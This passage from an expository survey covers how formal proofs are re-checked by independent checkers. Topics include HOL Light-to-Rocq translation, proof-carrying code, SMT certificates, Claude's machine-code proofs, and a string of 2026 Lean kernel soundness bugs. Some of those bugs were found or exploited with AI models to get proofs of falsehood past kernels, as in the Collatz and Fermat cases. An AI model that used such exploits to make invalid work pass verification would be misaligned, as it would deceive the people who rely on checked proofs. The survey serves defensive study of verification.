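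To fit the job into memory, hol2dk puts each theorem's proof in one or more files and declares its statement as an axiom in a separate file. Later proofs import only the statement, so Rocq can check many files at once without loading the proofs they depend on. OCaml's *package hol2dk* (2025) reports that treating some basic definitions in a similar way cut the time for Multivariate from 35 hours to 21.

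When a proof is split across files, checking each file separately is not enough. Suppose the proof of theorem A uses the statement of B, and the proof of B uses the statement of A. Each file would pass the checker, but neither theorem would be proved. This cannot happen by accident in hol2dk's recordings, because each step refers only to earlier ones. Anyone who receives split files from an untrusted source should check that there are no circular dependencies, that every proof file went through the checker, and that each one proves the statement declared for it.

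### From Dedukti into Rocq

People wanted translations like this long before AI systems wrote proofs. Thomas Hales's project to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, began with different parts written in Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. Several researchers tried to translate the parts into one system to make sure they fitted together. Blanqui recounts that the translations failed, and that the team finally formalised everything by hand in HOL Light.

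Moving a proof from Dedukti to another proof assistant, such as Rocq, also changes what a reader has to trust. Rocq's kernel checks the proof under Rocq's own rules, so it will reject any inference that passed only because of a bad rule in the Dedukti encoding. The reader then relies on the encoding mainly to preserve the statement's meaning, but has to trust Rocq's kernel and any axioms that the translation adds.

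Blanqui and Gontard (2026) need three such axioms in *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*. Two are the axioms about equal functions and equal propositions. The third lets a proof pick an object once it has shown that one exists. This combination contradicted the logic of older versions of Rocq, and the wish to use it was a main reason for changing that logic in version 8.0. In place of the `el` axiom, they translate HOL Light's types to Rocq types that each come with a chosen member.

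### Making the definitions match

A literal translation would be of little use to Rocq users because its theorems would be about HOL Light's natural numbers, not Rocq's. HOL Light builds its natural numbers from an infinite type, `ind`, by selecting a subset that behaves like 0, 1, 2 and so on. It then declares a new type, `num`, with functions to and from that subset. In Rocq, this declaration becomes five axioms. Three declare the type `num`, a function `mk_num` from `ind` to `num`, and a function `dest_num` in the other direction. Under the fourth, going from `num` to `ind` and back returns the original number. Under the fifth, going from `ind` to `num` and back returns the original element exactly when that element belongs to the chosen subset.

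To remove the axioms, Blanqui defined `mk_num` and `dest_num` for Rocq's own type `nat` and proved the fourth and fifth as theorems. Lambdapi then repeats the translation with `nat` in place of `num`. This is called aligning the two types. HOL Light's theorems about `num` use only these properties, so their proofs still work. A wrong alignment normally makes a proof fail, because Rocq checks both the alignment and everything that depends on it.

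Functions have to be aligned too. HOL Light defines addition using an operator that picks an object with a given property, in this case a function that satisfies 0 + n = n and (m + 1) + n = (m + n) + 1. To align it, one proves that Rocq's addition satisfies both equations and that no other function does. Blanqui and Gontard wrote a tactic for such proofs. They tried it on 72 functions that HOL Light defines by recursion in this way, and it worked for 71.

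The real numbers were harder because the two systems construct them differently. HOL Light starts with functions f on the natural numbers for which f(n)/n approaches a limit. It groups functions with the same limit to get the non-negative reals, then uses pairs of these to represent differences, which can be negative. Blanqui and Gontard first translated this construction into Rocq unchanged. They then proved that the result and Rocq's own reals are both complete ordered fields. An existing Rocq library proves that any two such fields are isomorphic, meaning that their elements correspond one to one in a way that respects addition, multiplication and order. If the correspondence didn't respect addition, a theorem about HOL Light's addition might not hold for Rocq's.

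These alignments take about 8,000 lines of Rocq in total, and some translated statements still need careful reading. For example, Rocq users gained the ratio test, which gives a condition for an infinite sum of vectors to converge. HOL Light's types can't depend on a number n, so the translated theorem can't refer to "vectors of length n". It uses a type N′ instead and takes the dimension to be the number of members of N′, or 1 if N′ is infinite. Another lemma connects this to the ordinary vectors in Mathematical Components (Mathcomp), a widely used Rocq library.

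The installable package, `rocq-hollight`, contains the definitions and statements but not the proofs, which are too big to distribute. Users therefore have to trust the theorems unless they run the script that regenerates and checks the proofs. For Multivariate, this takes several days with Mathcomp instead of 21 hours, because every file has to load Mathcomp first.

### From one Dedukti theory to another

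HOL Light's proofs could be translated directly into Rocq because Rocq's logic, with the three axioms, can express everything they use. For other pairs of systems, someone first has to convert the proof from one Dedukti theory to another. Traversié and Rabe built TranslationTemplates for this step.

One of their examples uses two descriptions of a group. The source theory has multiplication, an inverse and 1, while the target has only division and 1. The user translates x × y as x ÷ (1 ÷ y), and the inverse of x as 1 ÷ x. Every rewrite rule of the source must then hold by computation in the target. For instance, the source has the rule that x times its inverse rewrites to 1. Its left side becomes

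x ÷ (1 ÷ (1 ÷ x)),

which the target's rules reduce to x ÷ x and then to 1. Once all the rules and constants pass, every theorem about the first kind of group carries over to the second.

The tool, which is less than 400 lines of OCaml, produces a Dedukti file with a gap for each constant, labelled with the type the user's term must have. It copies the source theory's theorems and proofs below the gaps. Dedukti checks the completed file from scratch, so the tool does not have to be trusted.

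A reviewer still has to read the terms that fill the gaps. Suppose the source theory states its logical rules as axioms, and someone translates "p is provable" as "⊤ is provable" for every p. The axioms become trivially true and Dedukti accepts the file, but the translated theorems mean only that ⊤ is provable.

Some conversions also need additions to the target theory. To move theorems from natural numbers to integers, Traversié and Rabe represent each natural number as an integer paired with a proof that it is not negative. This requires a type for these pairs, a new form of implication, and an axiom that makes any two proofs of the same proposition interchangeable. In one case, rewrite rules in the source theory made two types equal that stayed different in the target, so Traversié and Rabe had to start from a version of the source theory that used axioms.

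Thiré translated the arithmetic library of Matita, a proof assistant related to Rocq, into Dedukti and exported it to several systems, including Rocq and PVS. In 2019 Dowek and Thiré proposed Logipedia, an online encyclopedia of formal proofs that people could use in different systems. Cauderlier and Dubois combined a lemma from Rocq with one from HOL Light and checked the resulting proof in Dedukti.

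Translating proofs from Rocq to HOL Light is much harder, because HOL Light needs a proof of each of the many equalities that Rocq settles by computation. A translator must also eliminate universes and types that depend on values, and no general method for this is known.

### The other translators

Blanqui and Gontard list tools for most major proof assistants, but for several they do not say how complete the tool is or whether anyone maintains it.

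| System | Into Dedukti | Out of Dedukti | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | hol2dk | Through OpenTheory | Maintained; release in November 2025 |
| OpenTheory | Holide | STTfaXport | Whole standard library translated in 2015; maintenance not stated |
| Isabelle/HOL | isabelle_dedukti | Through OpenTheory | Partial; in development in 2026 |
| Rocq | CoqInE | Lambdapi | Import partial; export maintained, for higher-order logic only |
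| Agda | Agda2Dedukti | Predicativize | Maintenance not stated |
| Matita | Yes | STTfaXport | Arithmetic library exported; maintenance not stated |
| PVS | Yes | STTfaXport | Received Matita's arithmetic library; maintenance not stated |

Lean has its own translator, Lean2dk. Isabelle's main logic is similar to HOL Light's, but Isabelle is harder to translate because it has extra features for organising theories, such as type classes. HOL4 should be easier because only the recording step has to be new, and Blanqui has started on it. Anyone re-checking an Isabelle or Rocq proof today will probably find features that the translator does not support.

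### Did the translations find any errors?

The papers by Assaf and Burel, by Blanqui, and by Blanqui and Gontard report no false theorems in the translated libraries and no kernel bugs. As far as these papers show, the re-checks only confirmed what the original kernels had accepted.

That is about what one would expect, since HOL Light's kernel is very small and the people who wrote these libraries were trying to prove true theorems. Translating a library will not reveal a kernel bug that none of its proofs triggers. To test whether this method catches bad proofs, someone would have to translate one, such as a proof of a falsehood that exploits a bug deliberately added to HOL Light's kernel.

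The evidence is strongest for the base library, which HOL Light, Dedukti, Lambdapi and Rocq have all accepted. In Rocq, Blanqui also proved the rules for "and", "or" and "there exists" that the Dedukti theory takes as given.

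## Checking proofs about programs and the output of automated solvers

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s, lets a computer safely run a program without trusting its author or compiler. The program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Necula wrote the proofs in LF, the framework that Dedukti extends. AI-written verified code poses much the same problem, except that the untrusted author is a model.

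### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Peter Lee first tried the idea on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs on each incoming network packet to decide which application should get it. A filter runs inside the operating system, so one stray memory access could crash the whole machine. Suppose every packet has at least 64 bytes, and a filter reads eight bytes starting at position 8, counting from 0. The exchange then goes like this:

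1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It sets out what a program may do (here, read bytes inside the packet), what it may assume (the packet's length n is at least 64) and which rules of logic a proof may use.
2. The producer works out a formula that must hold for the program to obey the policy, known as a verification condition. The read needs the first 16 bytes to exist, so the formula is "n ≥ 64 implies n ≥ 16".
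3. The producer proves the formula by any method and sends the machine code together with an LF proof term.
4. The receiver computes the verification condition again, from the code that arrived.
5. An LF checker confirms that the proof term has the type of that formula. If it does, the receiver runs the program without checking individual reads.

The fourth step stops the producer from sending a proof about some other program. If someone changes the filter to read from position 80, the condition becomes "n ≥ 64 implies n ≥ 88", which is false, so no valid proof exists. For a program with loops, the producer must also supply loop invariants, which are facts that hold on every pass through the loop.

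In 1996 Necula and Lee reported that checking took between 1 and 3 milliseconds for each of several filters they had written by hand in assembly language. Once checked, the filters needed no safety checks while running, and they were faster than filters made safe in other ways.

The receiver still has to trust the LF checker, the rules in the policy and the program that computes verification conditions. If that program overlooked one memory read, the formula would omit it, and a valid proof of the formula would not show that the filter is safe. The rules can also be unsound, as Christopher League and colleagues found with one of the typing rules in SpecialJ, a later system of this kind for Java.

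In 2001 Andrew Appel proposed a version called foundational proof-carrying code, which removes both the typing rules and the generator of verification conditions from the trusted base. The receiver defines the processor's instructions and program safety in higher-order logic, and the producer has to prove safety from those definitions. The producer also has to prove any typing rules it uses. By 2003 Appel and three colleagues had a system whose trusted base, including the checker, the logic and the safety definition, was under 2,700 lines. They estimated that this was about a tenth of the size of the trusted base in other systems. This approach made the proofs much harder, which is less of an obstacle now that AI systems can write them.

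### Stored proofs and solver answers

The proofs for CompCert and seL4 come from proof assistants. For CompCert, Rocq produces proof terms that someone could in principle export. But proofs of this kind take a lot of work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proof has eight times as many lines as the compiler.

Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, reduce the work by passing the proof to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which takes a formula that may involve arithmetic, arrays and other data types, and searches for values that make it true. To verify the packet filter, the tool would negate the verification condition and have the solver search for a number n with n ≥ 64 and n < 16. No such number exists, so the solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) and the tool reports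 that the read is safe. Programmers still have to add loop invariants and other hints when the solver can't complete the proof.

Automated solvers often leave no proof to re-check. *Checking Zenon Modulo Proofs in Dedukti* (Cauderlier and Halmagrand, 2015) describes them as programs of tens of thousands of lines that at best print a trace in their own format and at worst only answer yes or no. No kernel checks a bare "unsat" the way it would check a tactic's output, so the trusted base includes all of the solver's search code.

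The SMT solver cvc5 has had a soundness bug in its solver for finite fields. Cryptographic software makes heavy use of these number systems, in which, in the simplest case, arithmetic wraps around at a prime. As an invented example, suppose a program leaks a key whenever x² = 2 modulo 7. Then x = 3 triggers the leak, because 3² is 9, which wraps around to 2. A verifier uses the solver to check whether any x can trigger the leak. If the solver wrongly returns "unsat", meaning that no such x exists, the verifier reports that the program is safe.

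Running a second solver on the same query guards against a bug in the first, provided the second doesn't share it. It doesn't help if the verifier generated the wrong query, because both solvers would then answer that query correctly.

### Turning a solver's steps into a proof term

Some solvers can write down their reasoning. Two of them, veriT and cvc5, can use a format called Alethe. Here is a complete Alethe proof that q follows from "p or q" and "not p":

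```
(assume h1 (or p q))
(assume h2 (not p))
(assume h3 (not q))
(step t1 (cl p q) :rule or :premises (h1))
(step t2 (cl q)   :rule resolution :premises (t1 h2))
(step t3 (cl)     :rule resolution :premises (t2 h3))
```

To prove q, the solver assumes "not q" in `h3` and looks for a contradiction. `cl` marks a clause, a list of propositions at least one of which must be true. Step `t2` uses resolution to derive q from "p or q" and "not p". Step `t3` combines q with "not q" to get the empty clause, which can't be true.

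Dedukti needs a term for each step. In the style of the theory U described earlier, "not" and "or" have these rules:

```
Prf (not p)  ↪ Prf p → Prf bot
Prf (or p q) ↪ Πz:Prop. (Prf p → Prf z) → (Prf q → Prf z) → Prf z
```

A proof of "p or q" is a function that proves any z that follows from p and also follows from q. The resolution step `t2` then becomes

```
h1 q (λa:Prf p. h2 a q) (λb:Prf q. b)
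```

This term applies `h1` with q as the z to prove. The first function handles the case where p holds. It has a proof a of p, so `h2 a` proves falsehood, and a proof of falsehood proves anything, including q. In the second case q already holds. The whole term therefore has type `Prf q`, and applying `h3` to it proves falsehood, which is step `t3`. The full proof is

```
nnpp q (λh3:Prf (not q).
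  h3 (h1 q (λa:Prf p. h2 a q) (λb:Prf q. b)))
```

where `nnpp` is the classical principle that turns a proof of "not not q" into a proof of q.

In 2024, Alessio Coltellacci, Stephan Merz and Gilles Dowek proposed a general scheme for rebuilding SMT proofs in Lambdapi. The script starts with the goal's double negation, assumes the negated goal, and proves each solver step as a small lemma, ending with falsehood. *Formal Verification of Proofs from Automated Theorem Provers for Higher-Order Logic* (Taprogge, Blanqui and Steen, 2026) reports that the translation of Alethe proofs into Lambdapi is still in progress, as is a translation for Ethos, an SMT proof checker.

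LFSC (Logical Framework with Side Conditions), which Aaron Stump and colleagues designed for SMT proofs, extends LF by letting a proof rule call a small program. For the resolution step above, the certificate only has to name the two clauses and p. The checker runs a program that deletes p from one clause and "not p" from the other, then joins what remains. This keeps certificates short and checking quick, but these programs become part of the trusted base. If the resolution program also deleted q by mistake, it would return the empty clause, and the checker would accept a contradiction that doesn't exist.

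A Lambdapi proof can also use a program to shorten the work, but someone can first prove the program correct inside Lambdapi. Taprogge and colleagues do this to deal with steps that provers leave out of their proofs. In one of their examples, a prover starts from

f x = g x ∨ l

and concludes

l ∨ g x y = f x y.

The rule the prover cites only allows it to apply both functions to y, but the prover has also swapped the two sides of the equation and moved l to the front, without recording either change. Lambdapi needs a justification for both. To justify the move, Taprogge and colleagues wrote a program that reorders a clause, and proved once and for all that the new clause follows from the old one as long as it still contains every part of the old one. Lambdapi can check this condition by computation for each reordering.

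Provers also introduce new constants. From "not every x has property P", a prover will typically infer "P fails for `sk`", where `sk` is a new constant. This is harmless when the aim is to find a contradiction, but the inference isn't logically valid, because `sk` could stand for anything. Taprogge and colleagues solve this by defining `sk` with a choice operator, which picks an object without the property if there is one. The step then has an ordinary proof, but it requires an axiom for the choice operator.

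### Results on industrial and benchmark problems

Zenon Modulo is an automated prover for first-order logic that uses rewrite rules during its search, so Dedukti is a natural checker for it. Cauderlier and Halmagrand tested the combination on 12,876 proof obligations from industrial projects that used the B method. In this method, engineers develop a program from its specification in stages and prove that each stage is correct. Zenon Modulo proved 10,340 of the obligations, about 80%, and Dedukti accepted all of these proofs.

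A small example shows how rewriting keeps such proofs short. To prove that s − s = ∅ for every set s, the theory includes three rules:

```
s = t      ↪ ∀x. (x ∈ s ⇔ x ∈ t)
x ∈ ∅      ↪ ⊥
x ∈ s − t  ↪ x ∈ s ∧ x ∉ t
```

Zenon Modulo assumes that some set c is a counterexample. The first rule then implies that some x is in exactly one of c − c and ∅. If x is in ∅, the second rule turns this into falsehood. If x is in c − c, the third rule gives "x ∈ c and x ∉ c", a contradiction. The proof term has to record only the two cases.

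The solver no longer has to be trusted. Cauderlier and Halmagrand list Dedukti and the translation of each problem into its language as the remaining trusted parts. They also add the excluded middle as an axiom. An earlier version avoided this axiom by translating classical proofs into constructive ones, but was too slow for proofs of this size. An auditor also has to read the three rules above, which replace axioms of set theory, and trust the tool that generated the obligations from the B development. Dedukti receives only the obligations, so it can't detect a missing one.

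In September 2026 Taprogge and colleagues extended this sort of checking to Leo-III, a prover for higher-order logic. They tested it on 3,951 problems from TPTP, a standard test library. Given 60 seconds per problem, the ordinary version of Leo-III solved 1,803, and the version that writes Lambdapi proofs solved 1,784. Writing the proof raised the average running time from 2.00 to 2.11 seconds, and Lambdapi took another 0.76 seconds on average to check it. The average file grew from about 13 to 19 kilobytes.

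Lambdapi accepted all the files, but not every step in them had a proof. Of 35,578 steps, the tool rebuilt 28,512, or 80%. It marked the others with `admit`, which assumes the step as an axiom. An average proof had about 20 steps, so if the admitted steps were spread at random, only about 1% of the proofs would have none. They probably cluster, which would make the share of complete proofs higher, but it could still be far below 80%. Anyone relying on one of these files should search it for `admit`. Alethe proofs need a similar search, because the format has a rule called `hole` for steps that the solver does not justify.

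Many of the gaps arise because Leo-III records all the operations that convert a formula to clauses as a single step, so one unsupported operation blocks the whole step. Others remain because Lambdapi can't yet rewrite terms inside a "for all". Taprogge and colleagues have encoded every rule of Leo-III and written proofs by hand for examples of the rules that the tool doesn't cover, so the obstacle seems to be engineering, though there is a lot of it. The unfinished translator already takes 5,500 lines of code, about 14% of the size of Leo-III itself.

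The translation of Leo-III's proofs revealed errors in the original system, unlike the translations of HOL Light's libraries. Some of the proofs left out definitions that a checker needs. More seriously, one of Leo-III's rules for unification, the search for values that make two expressions equal, could produce an invalid match and lead to an unsound step. Leo-III has roughly 38,500 lines of code, far more than HOL Light's kernel, so a second check is more likely to find an error.

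### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

The largest collection of AI-written proofs about existing software came out on October 22, 2026. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running open-source code on many random inputs.

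Each library in OSS-Fuzz has test programs that pass an input to some of its functions and check for a crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems. Each theorem states that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that 239 test programs have such proofs and that the work took a few weeks.

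The theorems are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design. They assume a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of how Linux responds to the program's requests. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose kernel checked them. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that a program of 18,000 instructions took around 600,000 lines of proof, about 33 per instruction.

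This is close to Appel's design. The statement refers only to a model of the machine and a definition of safety, and anything Claude used to reach the proof has to pass Rocq's kernel.

According to OpenNET, trying to prove these theorems also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Claude patched bugs it found. The theorem for a patched library applies to the patched code, so it gives no assurance to people still running the earlier version.

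Outsiders with enough computing power can re-check part of this work by running Rocq on the published proofs. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications that Claude could not prove, and the trusted components that were not yet public. Checking the proofs in Dedukti is not realistic yet because the translator and encodings for Rocq are incomplete. Proofs about machine code may also rely on Rocq's fast evaluators for long calculations, and Dedukti would have to repeat those calculations by rewriting.

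One result from the same project can't be re-checked this way. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows Python's intended behaviour. Verus relies on an SMT solver, so both Verus and the solver stay in the trusted base.

### From a checked proof to a safe program

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but does not gain much confidence from hearing that a system is formally verified. Verified systems can still have bugs, and a second checker won't find bugs in behavior the theorem doesn't cover.

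A specification can leave out important properties. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy Anthropic's no-crash theorem. For one program, the zlib code in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved the much stronger claim that the code follows the published standard. The functions that no test program calls have no theorem.

Exceptions written into a theorem can be just as important. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the usual processor design in PCs and servers. The theorem covers every run from launch to exit and specifies how each run that reaches the program's own code must end. It also allows the program to crash in the start-up code of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, as long as it doesn't do anything else forbidden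 there. Someone who read only the announcement's headline might assume the theorem excludes such a crash.

Problems can also come from the formal model that stands in for the real program or machine. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic model restated the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, another specification language. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They call this a good way to find bugs, but a theorem about the Lean version covers the real code only where the two behave alike. The Python interpreter has a similar gap, since CPython, the standard version of Python, is not a formal specification. Anthropic ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so programs all involved known edge cases.

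A model of a processor can be wrong in the same way. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested several C compilers, including CompCert, with random programs. For one program, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction with an offset of −44,432. The instruction stores the offset in 16 bits, so the offset can't go below −32,768. CompCert's model of the processor had no such limit, so its correctness proof allowed the instruction. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, caught the mistake. Re-checking CompCert's proof in another system would not have revealed the mistake, because the proof was valid for the model.

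A proof about source code also depends on the compiler. *log who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes how AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, an implementation of zlib in Lean. Before lean-zip can run, it must be compiled and linked with Lean's runtime library, and a bug in the compiler or the library could make the program behave differently from what the agents proved. Proofs about machine code avoid this problem, which is why several recent projects work at that level. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code did so for the reference implementation of Signal's messaging protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. At ten seconds a line, a team could feasibly read those 26,000 lines, which would take about 72 hours in total.

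But a proof about machine code covers only that machine code. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage Leip quotes, that most people run the libraries in its project on x86 or ARM processors and load glibc separately at run time. The verified programs are for RISC-V and have a smaller C library, musl, built in. Even simple functions can differ greatly between the two C libraries. musl's string comparison function compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions, while the version glibc selected on Leip's x86 processor has 316, including 45 jumps. The proof therefore gives x86 users some evidence that the library's source code is sound, but it doesn't cover the program they run.

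Finally, every such theorem assumes that the hardware and the operating system behave as the model describes. Leip's theorem assumes a particular processor model, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the process. Anthropic's theorem leaves out threads, so it can't rule out errors that occur only when two parts of a program access the same memory at once. Neither theorem covers hardware faults, such as a memory chip flipping a stored bit.

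## How separate checkers have failed and what their agreement shows

A second checker is useful only if it rejects bad proofs that the first one accepts. In July 2026 two Lean checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the same invalid proof.

### The Collatz disproof

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

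On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof had no `sorry` placeholders, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Nanoda is the Rust kernel by Chris Bailey that Anthropic had used on the Fermat proof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of falsehood and reported it to Lean's developers, who had a fix within an hour. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the double failure to two unrelated bugs.

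The bug in the official kernel concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. A nested inductive type appears inside another type in its own definition, as when every node of a tree holds a list of trees. To process such a definition, Lean's kernel generates an auxiliary type that replaces the nested part, and it relied on checking that type. But some types take an argument, called a phantom parameter, that their members never use. A type of measurements might take "metres" or "feet" as an argument, although each measurement is stored as a plain number. A phantom argument disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked it. An author could hide a badly typed expression there and use the resulting type to prove anything.

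nanoda did check that argument. Its own bug was in projections, which extract one field from a structure, such as the first coordinate of a pair. A projection names the kind of structure it applies to, and nanoda did not verify that name. The expression that Kumar's proof hid from the official kernel was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had just become available. Either way, anyone running the latest nanoda would have seen the disproof fail.

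A third checker might not have helped. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is a Lean kernel written in Lean, part of a project to prove such a kernel correct. It had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro ported its handling of inductive types from the official code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Carneiro's correctness proof did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura expects that finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

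Ordinary users could not have triggered this bug by accident, because the part of Lean that processes their files also checks the hidden argument. An exploit needs a metaprogram, a Lean program that passes a definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls suggestions to restrict metaprograms misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter memory, and the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the exploit worked even with Comparator's precautions, because the kernel that replayed the exported proof had the bug.

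### Other bugs found in 2026

AI models had already been finding bugs in proof checkers for several months. In an experiment by Stérin in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. The model had more hints for some systems than for others, so these counts don't show which systems are safer. On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug in the official kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, so comparator users were safe.

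After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found further programming mistakes, which led to six fixes. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of these mistakes. This is weaker support for second checkers than it may seem, because most of the mistakes did not threaten anyone who followed the recommended procedure. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of the six as soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness issue, and two as no known danger. Only one of the soundness bugs affected comparator users. For the other two, replaying the proof in a fresh process was enough, and no second kernel was needed.

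More serious bugs followed in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists several, of which three are particularly informative about second checkers.

One problem was in a cache where the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal by computation. If it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it treated a and c as equal from then on. But Lean's equality test misses some equalities, so a fresh comparison of a and c could fail. The result of a comparison could therefore depend on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier.

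This caused trouble with recursors, the functions that the kernel generates for inductive types so that users can define functions by recursion and prove theorems by induction. For a carefully built definition, the kernel generated a recursor whose computation rule did not fit its type. Selsam reported the bug, using OpenAI's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits, both of which nanoda rejected. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records that four versions of the official kernel accepted a proof of this kind, and that replaying the proof only made the kernel generate the same broken recursor again.

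The next bug was in both the official kernel and nanoda. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it has to stop users from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, if two proofs of one proposition contained different data, those data would have to be equal too. A kernel must therefore determine whether a type is a proposition. When the official kernel could not determine this, it treated the type as something other than a proposition and allowed the extraction. nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of falsehood. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug, even though it descends from the official kernel. They had to apply the fix twice because the code for inductive types contained its own copy of the faulty test.

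The third bug was in memory management. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object with a 32-bit counter, which an attacker could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The overflow corrupted the kernel's memory and could lead to a proof of falsehood. Re-checking the largest AI-written proofs requires machines with far more memory than that. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected.

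| Flaw in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in a nested type (Collatz) | Did not have this bug, but an old version accepted the proof through another | Had the same bug |
| Failure to recognise some universes as possibly that of propositions | Caught it | Not stated |
| Cache that depended on the order of questions | Caught both exploits | Not stated |
| Wrong answer about whether a type is a proposition | Accepted the bad proof | Believed not to have it |
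| Overflowing reference counter | Unaffected | Not stated, but runs on the same runtime |

Checkers can also fail together because they rely on the same library or accept the same axiom. The same August release requires a newer version of GMP, the library Lean uses for very large integers, because older versions had bugs that could in rare cases give Lean incorrect results. A separately written kernel that used the same old library could have made the same mistake. The bogus Fermat proof from Trail of Bits, which came out of a code review with GPT-5.6, exploited an error in a low-level function for slicing strings. A second kernel would have received the same extra axiom from Lean's compiler and, if its settings permitted the axiom, would have accepted the proof too.

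Shared code explains why lean4lean had the Collatz bug, but not why nanoda, which isn't a port, had the bug about propositions. lean4lean is a port and apparently didn't have that second bug. Tracing which checkers were copied from others is a sensible first test of independence, but it won't reveal cases where two programmers separately made the same mistake about a difficult rule.

### The Kernel Arena

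Lean's developers collect exploits like these in a public test suite. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena compared 36 checkers, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. Its suite contained 97 invalid proofs, and the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all of them. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one.

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. Many of the invalid proofs exploit old bugs that the main kernels' developers have since fixed, so those kernels should reject them. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* also explains that the Arena counts every nanoda failure as a rejection, so a crash on an invalid proof would count as a correct answer. The tests reveal more about newer checkers. Six of them accepted the same invalid proof about a nested type, although two of the six come from the same version of one project. One, metalean-fast, still accepted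 the Collatz exploit four months after the fix.

Checkers also disagree about valid proofs. lean4lean rejected seven valid tests, including a large formalisation named for the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. A rejection is therefore a reason to investigate, and the cause may be the second checker rather than the proof.

For 30 other tests, the Arena has no expected answer. One of them, which came out of the discussion of the Collatz fix, is a nested definition in which a parameter changes where it should stay fixed. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, nobody knows a way to derive a falsehood from it. In November the official kernel rejected this definition, while nanoda and lean4lean accepted it. When kernels disagree about such a case, someone has to decide what Lean's logic permits before calling any of them wrong.

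### Paulson's objection

Two days after Gopinathan's bug report, *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) used the episode to argue against storing proof terms. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case nanoda missed the error too. He sees proof terms as a backup that is a constant burden to keep and doesn't work when the kernel fails.

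In Paulson's analogy, the weight of the spare car caused the breakdown. He observes that the systems with proof terms are the ones that build features such as inductive types and recursive functions into the kernel. Isabelle constructs them outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in that code cannot create a contradiction. This work is laborious, but it has already been done. He doesn't claim that Isabelle is free of soundness bugs, and he recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares about soundness above all.

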